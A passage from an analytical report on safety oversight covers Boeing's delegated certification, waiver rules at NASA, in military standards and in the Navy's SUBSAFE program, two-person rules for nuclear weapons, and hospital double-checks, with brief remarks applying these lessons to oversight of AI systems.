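The expert panel then spent a year examining how Boeing's unit worked, conducting more than 250 interviews and reading over 4,000 pages of documents. In 2021 Boeing had separated the unit's management from its design engineers, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson. The panel thought the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which help decide who loses work first. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments. Others officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. Company supervisors also took part in the yearly audit of each engineer's delegated work.

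Boeing could not give the panel any measurements of whether its changes were working. The panel relied heavily on interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand, which seems more likely to have suppressed complaints than encouraged them. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

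In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). It alleged that Boeing had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule after the member had found that the airplane did not meet the standards. If the allegation is true, Boeing tried to reverse a correct finding almost three years after Congress had outlawed such interference. The FAA said it had used its maximum penalty authority, but the proposed fine, which also covered hundreds of quality violations, equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

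That same month the FAA began returning work to Boeing. It had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. At first, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all jets of both models, saying the two sides had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

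The weekly turns were a sensible trial because they let the FAA compare its inspections with Boeing's. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them, and the two groups inspected different airplanes. A harder test would have had both inspect the same airplane without seeing each other's results, in a month when deliveries were late.

The FAA has raised its limit on MAX production from 38 airplanes a month to 47. It imposed the limit after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. In November 2026, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver airplanes from a new 737 line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

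### For and against delegation

The Alaska Airlines accident weakens the case for having the FAA do everything itself. FAA inspectors were issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate when Boeing delivered that airplane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The spot where the bolts belonged was hidden behind the cabin wall, so a final inspection by a federal employee was no better at finding the defect than one by a Boeing employee would have been. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, argues that letting Boeing issue certificates again frees his inspectors to look for defects earlier in production.

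Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, and the FAA had been delegating for more than 50 years. But that figure excludes the two MAX crashes, because the airplanes belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. The MCAS emails may be better evidence for delegation, since Boeing's delegated engineers asked the right question about the sensor years before anyone at the FAA did.

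Three unions representing FAA staff made the opposing case in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They wrote that expecting a company with a large financial stake to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature." They also doubted that audits would catch bad approvals months or years later, when many airplanes would already be carrying passengers. Delegation can also lead to more delegation, because specialists who no longer review designs lose the skill to check those who do.

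In the earlier notation, a delegated engineer has a personal reason to hold out when *spL* > *tD*. The company controls *t*, the engineer's share of the cost of delay, through pay, assignments and furloughs. Any safety body staffed by a company's own employees, including one inside an AI developer, has the same weakness. The repairs changed some of the conditions around the engineer more than others.

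| Feature | While Boeing was certifying the MAX | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of unit members | Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval of new engineers |
| Pay and career | Boeing | Boeing |
| Management of the unit | Close to the design organization | A separate safety organization, though some old reporting lines survived in 2024 |
| Interference by a supervisor | Breach of the company's duties as ODA holder | Also unlawful for the supervisor |
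| Automatic flight controls | Boeing had wide discretion over how to present them | Boeing must disclose how they work and can fail |

The disclosure rule is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it lets the FAA find out that a system exists and decide whether to keep the review, without depending on one employee's courage. A ban on interference helps only after a member has refused to sign and somebody has reported the pressure.

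The FAA also cannot simply ask unit members to report everything they see. The panel found that FAA staff were already asking some members about suppliers and quality problems outside their delegated work, and it told the agency to stop. Colleagues who see a delegated engineer as an informant will stop bringing problems to that person, and some Boeing employees were already reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members.

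Pay is the largest gap. NASA's warrant holders charged their hours to a pool that program managers could not cut, and the FAA could run a similar pool with money from manufacturers. Unit members would still work beside the designers and keep their knowledge of the airplane, but a supervisor with a late delivery would no longer influence their salaries. They might still want a promotion back into design, so the pool would also have to offer them a career.

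## Who may approve a waiver, and how are waivers kept from becoming routine?

A delegated engineer at Boeing decides whether an airplane meets its requirements. If it does not, someone else may still be able to let it fly by granting a waiver. Large projects need waivers because nobody can write thousands of requirements in advance that all suit the finished machine. Most organizations that grant waivers follow two rules. Under the owner rule, whoever set a requirement must approve any departure from it. Under the escalation rule, a larger risk needs a more senior approver.

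### The owner rule at NASA

NASA calls it "tailoring" when a project adjusts a requirement to fit its own needs. Its governance handbook lists tailoring among the agency's checks and balances, along with technical authority and formal dissent. A project must meet every requirement set by a higher level of the agency unless it gets formal relief. The organization that set the requirement decides whether to grant relief, unless it has formally delegated that decision. If the requirement is wrong for everyone, a project can ask that organization to rewrite it.

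The owner of a requirement knows why it exists, and the project team may not. The owner can also notice when five project managers want relief from the same rule, while each of them sees only one reasonable exception.

Letting only a requirement's owner waive it doesn't help when that owner is also responsible for the schedule. Mulloy's O-ring waivers followed this rule, because he had imposed the constraint himself. The Shuttle program also followed it when waiving its own standards, which is why the Columbia board wanted someone outside the program to control both the standards and the waivers.

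### The escalation rule in MIL-STD-882E

The U.S. military's rule for matching risks to approvers starts with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers identify a hazard and rate how severe the resulting accident could be. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause someone to miss work or cost at least $100,000, and a negligible one would do less harm.

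Engineers then estimate the probability of the accident over the life of the item and look up the risk level. The numbers in the first column are examples from the standard.

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
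| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate instruction, the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), specifies who may accept each level of risk. The program manager may accept low and medium risks, and the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, may accept serious ones. High risks must be accepted by the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of the Army, Navy or Air Force. A representative of the equipment's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

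The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. It therefore sets no upper limit on acceptable risk, and a worse risk only needs a more senior signature. All three approvers work in the chain that buys and delivers the equipment. A component acquisition executive oversees more programs than a program manager and may care less about a delay to any one of them, but is still responsible for delivery. Only the user representative comes from outside that chain.

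The standard treats waivers less strictly than hazards. One of its tasks has the contractor work out how much risk a proposed waiver would add and warn the program manager if the waiver would make the system less safe. But the task is binding only if the contract specifies it. If a contract specifies no tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements apply.

Edition E is still in force. In June 2026, a standards catalogue listed the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is edition E with one set of amendments, as the latest version. The amendments came out of a Pentagon plan to reduce harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) described a working group that had found 62 gaps in the standard, but edition F was then only a proposal.

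### SUBSAFE

The U.S. Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, keeps waiver decisions further from the people responsible for the schedule. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy does not know the exact cause, but Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan described the most likely sequence to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and salt spray shorted the electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought Thresher to the surface.

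Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on a "not-to-delay" basis, and found 14 percent substandard. If the other joints were similar, Thresher went back to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

The Navy created SUBSAFE that June. It covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what lets the crew recover from flooding. Other programs handle fire, weapons and the reactor. Within that boundary, three independent offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command divide the work:

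- Program managers run cost, schedule and construction, and must comply with the requirements.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and rules on waivers through warrant holders, like those NASA had in 2005.
- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages the program and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that Navy program managers may not tailor a requirement without approval from both of the other offices, and found that NASA's requirements were easier to waive. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy treated departures from the requirements as exceptions.

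Before a submarine's sea trials, the program manager must assemble "objective quality evidence," meaning signed records of particular welds, materials and tests. Without these records the submarine is not certified, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." The program must therefore show that the submarine is safe, which is the burden of proof Lund said applied to shuttle launches before the night of the Challenger teleconference.

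The technical authority and the safety office review the records. The program manager then presents them to a certifying official, who must confirm that everyone concurs and resolve any dissent. When Sullivan testified, the certifying official for a new submarine was the program executive officer for submarines, who was also responsible for delivering it. That officer signed only after the technical authority and the safety office had agreed, and neither office had a delivery date to meet. The Navy holds a second review after the sea trials.

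Certification must also be maintained. Anyone who later works on a part inside the SUBSAFE boundary must record and sign for the work, and crews and shipyards must repeat certain inspections on a fixed schedule. Auditors check individual submarines, including a sample of the installed equipment, and the organizations that do the work, up to Navy headquarters.

The program still became lax in its third decade. In the mid-1980s, audits and component failures led the Navy to order a broad review, which found that people had become complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals. The safety office became an independent organization only in September 1985, 22 years after the program began.

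A recent check, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), was more favorable. It covered three Virginia-class attack submarines. In June 2023 squadron auditors had rated the SUBSAFE program aboard one of them, the New Hampshire, as below standards. They listed six deficiencies, two of which needed immediate correction, and the crew fixed them. Headquarters audits in 2024 and 2025 produced 15 recommendations, of which the Navy had closed 14. The remaining one concerned the storage of serialized records, and the Navy had extended its deadline to 31 May 2026.

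The inspector general judged this oversight effective. But the three submarines were the ones that happened to be in port, and the investigators read only four maintenance packages, from two of the submarines. They mainly checked whether the auditors had done their audits, not whether an audit would catch a bad weld.

Signed records can also be false. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma that cast steel for submarine hulls, pleaded guilty in 2021 to falsifying the results of strength and toughness tests. She had done so for decades, and the Navy accepted the numbers.

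### What SUBSAFE's loss record can prove

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, by Sullivan's count, an average of one every three years. After that it lost one, Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. As of 2019, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 19 submarines in those 56 years. That gap is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE need not be the whole cause. Collisions sank seven of the 16, and SUBSAFE does not prevent collisions. Only three of the losses came after the Second World War, and only one of those, Thresher, was a case of flooding from the submarine's own failed equipment. One such loss in 18 years suggests about three in the next 56. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-20 chance of getting through the whole period without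 one. The Navy also started SUBSAFE because of Thresher, so the "before" period was bound to contain at least one disaster.

Much else changed after 1963, including submarine design, crew training and the culture of the nuclear fleet. Every year, people who work on submarines watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a hull collapsing. The loss record is not enough to separate the effects of these changes from those of the independent waiver power or the audits.

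"Lost" is also used narrowly here, so the count excludes Miami, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012. The record is good evidence that the whole package keeps submarines from flooding, but much weaker evidence that the three-way split is the reason, or that the split would work as well for an organization with less money, less discipline or a less clearly defined hazard.

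### The Navy's reorganization in 2026

The Navy is now moving technical authority toward its delivery managers. In March 2026 it created several portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related programs, including one for undersea programs. Jason Potter, the Navy's acting acquisition chief, said they receive "most technical authority" from the systems commands, with the goal that they not have to check with other senior officers before deciding (Breaking Defense, *Navy unveils acquisition reform, establishes five more PAE organizations*, 2026). About 70 percent of technical, contracting and sustainment functions will move to the new executives, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy* (2026).

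Vice Admiral Seiko Okano, a senior acquisition officer, argued that program managers had controlled very few of the factors that decide whether a program succeeds, and that nobody could say who was accountable. Putting one person in charge would solve that problem. But Okano also said that the new system's primary measure of success is speed of delivery, so an executive whom the Navy judges by speed would then supervise many of the engineers who say whether the equipment is safe.

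The announcements do not mention SUBSAFE, and in April the inspector general still described the head of the Naval Sea Systems Command as responsible for it. If the Navy ever gave the undersea executive the power to waive SUBSAFE requirements, it would be adopting the arrangement that the Columbia board criticized at NASA.

The reorganization also affects the approval levels in the military standard. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), program executive officers, who accept serious risks, received the new title on 4 July. In the Air Force this is partly a change of name, but in the Navy the new executives will also control many of the engineers whose ratings determine whether a risk counts as serious.

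### 3,233 waivers

In 2003 the Shuttle program's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, failure of the part and any backups would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. The program had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, or about 77 percent. More than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years, during which the Shuttle had flown dozens of missions.

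The total exaggerates the danger in one way, because many of the waivers recorded a permanent fact about the design. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and many parts of a spacecraft cannot have a backup. But when three-quarters of the most dangerous items have a waiver, having one no longer helps managers decide which items to worry about.

The reasons behind the waivers were also weak. A review after Challenger found that NASA had few formal criteria for granting them and that the written justifications seemed biased toward proving the design safe. The Columbia board read some hazard reports that classed a danger as an "accepted risk" because earlier flights had gone well. Only the most expert users could use the waiver section of the problem database. No person or office in the program's management was responsible for adding up risks above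 the subsystem level.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a waiver adds a 1 in 200 chance of losing the vehicle on each flight. A manager who renews it before each flight accepts only that 0.5 percent risk, but over 20 flights the chance of a loss is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent. Over 100 flights it is 39 percent. Nobody ever decides to accept these cumulative risks, because each renewal covers only one flight.

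The risks from separate waivers add up in the same way. If they are unrelated, three such waivers over 20 flights give a 26 percent chance of a loss. If each of the Shuttle's 3,233 waivers had added a one in a million chance of a loss per flight (a made-up figure), together they would have added a chance of about 1 in 310 per flight, or 28 percent over 100 flights.

A run of safe flights is weak evidence that a risk estimate is correct. If a program estimated the risk at 1 in 200 per flight and the true risk were 1 in 20, it would still have more than a one-in-three chance of 19 safe flights in a row.

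Whether a program counts risk per flight or over the item's life can also change who has to sign. In the military standard's matrix, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a catastrophe is remote, so the risk is serious and a program executive officer can accept it. If that is the chance per flight, the chance over 20 flights is about 1 in 100, which is occasional. The risk is then high, and the component acquisition executive must decide. The standard correctly asks for the probability over the item's life, but it also defines an "event risk" for one configuration during one event, such as a test. A program that rated each flight as a separate event could stay below the threshold for high risk indefinitely.

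### Making waivers end

An expiry date is the simplest remedy because it keeps a forgotten waiver from staying in force, as more than 1,160 of the Shuttle's apparently did. If a waiver expires after five flights, the sixth cannot go ahead unless somebody signs again. The date has to be tied to a required check, or people will ignore it. For example, before a submarine dives, squadron officials go through a checklist to confirm that no urgent correction is outstanding.

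New evidence can also end a waiver. A waiver might assume that damage will stay below a certain depth, and lapse as soon as someone measures deeper damage. The Navy's safety staff value near misses for this reason. "You have to actually pick them apart and find the rest," one staff member told DVIDS.

Waivers can also become routine through renewal. Whoever granted a waiver has a personal reason to believe it was sound, and refusing to renew it can look like admitting a mistake. An organization could let one warrant holder grant a waiver, send the first renewal to another, and refuse a second renewal unless the program has paid for a permanent fix. But each new reviewer knows less about the history, so the file has to contain the original objections and the reasons for overruling them.

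A running total shows the combined risk of waivers that were signed separately. If a program may accept no more than a 2 percent chance of loss from waivers, the 1 in 200 waiver uses up that allowance in four flights, and the program must then fix the part or ask for a higher limit. The technical authority should keep the total, since a program that keeps its own can make room for more waivers by lowering its risk estimates. Even an honest total can greatly understate the danger of two waivers on the same joint, because one failure can cause the other. The number and age of open waivers are cruder measures, but they don't depend on estimates.

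Publishing waiver requests lets people outside the organization object. The FAA normally invites public comment on requests for exemptions. In late 2023 Boeing requested an exemption until May 2026 for the smallest 737 MAX, whose engine anti-ice system could overheat and break parts of the engine housing if pilots left it on too long in dry air. Larger MAX models were already flying with the same problem, with pilots instructed to limit the system's use. Senator Tammy Duckworth objected publicly, and in January 2024 Boeing withdrew the request and promised to fix the system instead. A panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX earlier that month, so publication may have worked partly because people were already paying attention. The Navy cannot publish the weak points of its submarines, but it can show its waivers to auditors and to engineers on other programs.

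### Too many signatures

Escalation takes up senior officials' time. If one NASA official had reviewed all 3,233 Shuttle waivers every year, that would have meant about 13 each working day. At an hour per waiver, each annual review would have taken more than a year and a half of full-time work. The official would start signing without reading, and the signatures would do harm because everyone below would assume that a senior person had checked the waivers.

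Senior people also see less of the evidence. The Columbia board noted that information gets "rolled-up" and simplified as it rises through a hierarchy. During Columbia's last flight, Boeing engineers wrote in the title of a slide summarizing the foam strike that the test data indicated "conservatism," and in its last line that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests. Their briefing took 40 minutes, but the subject was a three-minute item by the time it reached the team managing the mission.

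One way to keep waivers from becoming routine is to reduce the need for them. A repeated request usually means the requirement or the hardware is wrong, and an organization that corrects one or the other can treat the remaining waivers as exceptions. SUBSAFE changed its certification criterion 37 times in its first 11 years. It also kept its scope narrow, so its reviewers do not spend their time on every problem a submarine can have.

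Escalating waivers more selectively would also help. A warrant holder can decide most small waivers, provided that auditors regularly take a sample and rate the risks again from scratch. These audits make it harder for a program to avoid escalation by understating risks. Senior officials would then see only cases where the program and the technical authority disagree or the running total reaches its limit. They would also need to hear each objection directly from the person who made it.

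An organization can look for rubber-stamping by recording how often each approver refuses a waiver, sends it back or attaches a condition. An approver who never refuses may be careless, or may have staff who stop bad requests early. Reviewing a few of the approved requests in depth would show which it is.

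## When does a two-person rule add protection?

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part before an action can happen. The U.S. military applies it to nuclear weapons, and many hospitals apply it to high-risk drugs. The rule can strengthen a safety gate because a mistake has to get past two people instead of one, but the second person adds much only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Hospital studies suggest that the gain is often small.

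### The rule for nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear safety, bars anyone from being alone where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components. Two people may work in such a "no-lone zone" only if each has passed a reliability screening, had safety training and knows the task's safety requirements. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" by the other, and must step in at once to stop it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. Giving a lone person the opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if nothing happens.

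Locks add protection beyond having two people watch each other. A vault for critical components may have two padlocks, with no one person able to open both, or a single lock that needs two combinations. In a Minuteman missile launch center, two officers have to turn their keys and switches at the same moment. According to the National Park Service, the switches at Delta One, a former launch center, were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. Two separate crews must also each send a launch "vote," according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, so one crew cannot launch alone.

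The rule depends on both people paying attention. Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, wrote that crews had long slept on duty in breach of the two-person rule and that the Air Force ignored it. In 1977 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would have to serve more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep. To compensate, it removed the unlock code from the launch centers. A crew then could not launch until the code arrived with a launch order from higher command, and this protection did not depend on anyone in the crew staying awake. Blair quotes the command's official history for this change. The Air Force disputes his related claim that the earlier code was eight zeros.

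The U.S. Air Force described the purpose of the two-person rule more modestly in 2020 than in 2013. In *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the purpose was to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. In the 2020 instruction, it is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

### Separation of duties

The two launch officers have the same power and the same chain of command. The two-person rule protects against one officer who is careless, ill or malicious, but not against a bad order, because both officers receive the order and are supposed to obey it. Wiese reports that the Air Force's reliability screening looks for people who might launch without orders and for people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Other crews can override a crew that tries to block an authorized launch.

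No two-person rule applies to the president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers may ask whether an order is legal, but this is more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The usual defense of this arrangement is that a president facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. That defense is weaker when the United States would be striking first, and members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict first use. In a poll cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with one person having this power.

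Separation of duties divides the powers needed for a task among people in different reporting lines. In a company, the employee who orders goods may not also approve the payment. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) bars the people who install tamper-evident seals from storing and counting them, which makes it harder for someone to break a seal and quietly replace it. An office that gives an independent safety analysis may not be directly responsible for designing, producing or operating the weapon system.

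When a schedule creates a conflict of interest, separation of duties protects better than a two-person rule. Two managers can satisfy a two-person rule by co-signing a waiver, but if they share a delivery date, both have a reason to sign. The four Thiokol managers who reversed the company's advice before Challenger's launch all had the same customer to keep. SUBSAFE, by contrast, requires agreement from offices that have no delivery date.

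### How much a second checker can catch

Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of errors. If a second checker also misses 10 percent and the two fail independently, an error gets past both 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), a tenth as often as with one checker.

Two checkers may read the same smudged label or have learned the same wrong procedure. When one cause makes supposedly separate safeguards fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A standard way to allow for it is to divide each checker's misses into shared and independent ones. If each checker misses 10 percent of errors and 30 percent of those misses have a common cause, both checkers miss 3 percent of errors for the same reason. Each misses another 7 percent independently, so they both miss the same error this way about 0.5 percent of the time (0.07 × 0.07). Together, they miss about 3.5 percent of errors.

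Each checker may also take less care because the other is there. If each now misses 20 percent, common causes account for 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, and the private misses coincide 0.14 × 0.14 of the time, or about 2 percent. The pair misses about 8 percent, little better than one careful checker working alone.

| Assumption | Each checker misses | The pair misses | Compared with one careful checker |
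|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10% | 1% | 90% fewer errors get through |
| 30 percent of misses have a common cause | 10% | 3.5% | 65% fewer |
| Common causes, and both relax | 20% | 8% | 20% fewer |

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the 30 percent for waiver approvers or launch officers. Still, two results hold for a wide range of figures. First, if the checkers relax a little more, until each misses 24 percent, the pair is no better than the careful individual. Second, a third checker hardly helps when the misses have common causes. In the second row of the table, a third person would reduce misses only from 3.5 to 3.0 percent, but cutting the shared part of the misses from 30 to 10 percent would reduce them to 1.8 percent. An organization with money for a third checker would do better to spend it on making the first two less alike.

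On 30 August 2007, an Air Force B-52 bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Four groups were supposed to check the missiles before takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. If each group had independently missed one such error in ten, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times.

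The four checks were not independent. The crew that hauled the missiles to the airplane did not inspect them, and Minot's control center did not look up their status in a database, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. The bomber's navigator checked the missiles under only one wing, which were the harmless ones. Skipping checks had apparently become normal at Minot, and a shared habit can defeat any number of checkers. After the missiles had sat on the ground at Barksdale for nine hours, a crew from a different base followed the procedure and found the warheads. The Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, examined the systemic causes and made 16 recommendations.

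### What hospitals have measured

Nurses give drugs often enough for researchers to observe them and count the errors, which is not possible with missile launches. In an older study cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. This 29 percent reduction is closer to the last row of the table than to the first. That is about one error prevented per 1,160 doses, and the researchers doubted that the effect was clinically important.

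Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in hospitals. Only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was insufficient evidence that two checkers were better than one. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a later review, restates this as a finding that double-checking is not effective. That goes too far, because most of the studies did not establish whether the second check was independent.

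Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital. Reviewers who did not know how each dose had been checked looked for errors. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer separately. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked more than 93 percent of these, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent.

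Where the hospital required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with one. The difference was not significant, and the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. This is good evidence that primed checks add little, but the 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independent checks help.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these doses. A second nurse may pay more attention when a colleague asks for help with a particular dose than when the check is routine. But the nurses who ask for help may also be more careful, and an observational study cannot fully separate these explanations. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* has the same difficulty. It reports a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses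 with double-checking, but wards that have time for a second check may simply be less busy.

Each double-check in Westbrook's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes. At that speed and the older study's rate, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This estimate combines two very different studies, so it is only rough, but it helps explain why busy staff cut the check short. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the obstacles, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, a lack of free colleagues and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

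In two simulations of these conditions, double-checks missed errors or were left incomplete. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had made 29 errors before the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Emergencies and exercises differ from ordinary ward work, but double-checking is supposed to protect patients in emergencies too.

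### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire for three reasons. Each new guard might secretly be working for the terrorists, and one insider can defeat the whole force. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the job. Finally, people who feel better protected may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

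Sagan modeled shirking by assuming that one guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84 percent effective together, three are 83 percent, five are 56 percent and six are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse came from Sagan's choice to subtract a fixed amount for each added guard. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92 percent with five guards and then declines only slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, it approaches 100 percent. Bunn thought the milder models more plausible because many facilities use large guard forces, but he acknowledged that no public data could settle the question and proposed testing it with mock attacks.

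The second guard helps in all of these models, including Sagan's. The models differ on the third and later guards, so Sagan's point about shirking applies more to a long chain of approvals than to a two-person rule. *With safety and security, more can be less*, by the design researcher Don Norman, gives an example of such a chain. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman (2004) suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, which is plausible but impossible to check.

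Bunn's answer to the insider problem was that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule on its most critical tasks. Suppose that one guard in 1,000 is disloyal. If ten guards can each do serious harm alone, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 1 percent. If serious harm takes two disloyal guards, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that guards become disloyal independently, so it fails if one recruits another. Still, requiring people to act in pairs reduces the insider risk that grows with each person who can act alone.

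Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. As managers hired more guards, security rose at first and then fell before it reached their target, because infiltrators joined too. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to an insider but did not directly reduce security. The fall in security depends on assuming that the ability to supervise guards stays constant as their number grows, so it is a better argument for expanding screening along with hiring than for not hiring. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that other critics thought Sagan had overstated the dangers of redundancy. Bunn and Sagan disagreed only slightly, and ten years later they wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* together.

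### What makes the second person count

The second person has to be hard to bypass. Norman added a fourth problem to Sagan's list, which is that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that keep them from finishing their work. A signature line is easy to bypass because the second person can sign before checking. A lock that needs two keys is harder to bypass, and a code sent from elsewhere is harder still.

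The two people should also reach their answers separately. A second nurse would calculate a drug dose from the prescription and the patient's weight before seeing the first nurse's figure. An engineer reviewing a waiver would read the test data before the program's summary. This takes longer than checking an answer the reviewer has already seen, so an organization can do it only for a short list of dangerous actions.

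Whoever asks for approval should not choose the approver. If each colleague would refuse a bad request nine times out of ten, someone who can ask seven of them has a better than even chance of getting it approved. The organization should assign the second person and record every refusal, so that a refused request goes to someone senior rather than to a more lenient colleague. If the danger is schedule pressure, the second person also needs a different boss from the requester.

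Two vetoes also stop more good work than one. If each person wrongly refuses 5 percent of sound requests, the pair blocks nearly 10 percent, which is another reason to have a quick route of appeal.

An organization can test whether two checkers are independent by planting known errors and recording each person's answers separately. Suppose it plants 200 errors and each checker misses 20. If the checkers are independent, about two errors should get past both. If seven do, as in the second row of the table, something the checkers have in common is causing both to miss errors. The test works for two nurses, and it would work for a second approver of an AI system's actions. The results will probably make checkers look better than they are in ordinary work, because people pay more attention when they know they may be tested. Bunn pointed out the same limit in mock attacks, where the guards know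 they won't be shot.

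## Does separating the veto change what gets decided?

Nurses' errors are common enough for researchers to count, but spacecraft and reactor accidents are too rare to show whether an independent veto prevents them. If a veto cut the chance of losing a vehicle from 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 200, a researcher would need about 4,700 flights with the veto and 4,700 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Shuttle flew 135 times. The best measurements of the effects of independence therefore come from fields where people make many similar decisions and somebody can check the results, such as pollution audits, drug approvals and banking.

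### Pollution audits in Gujarat

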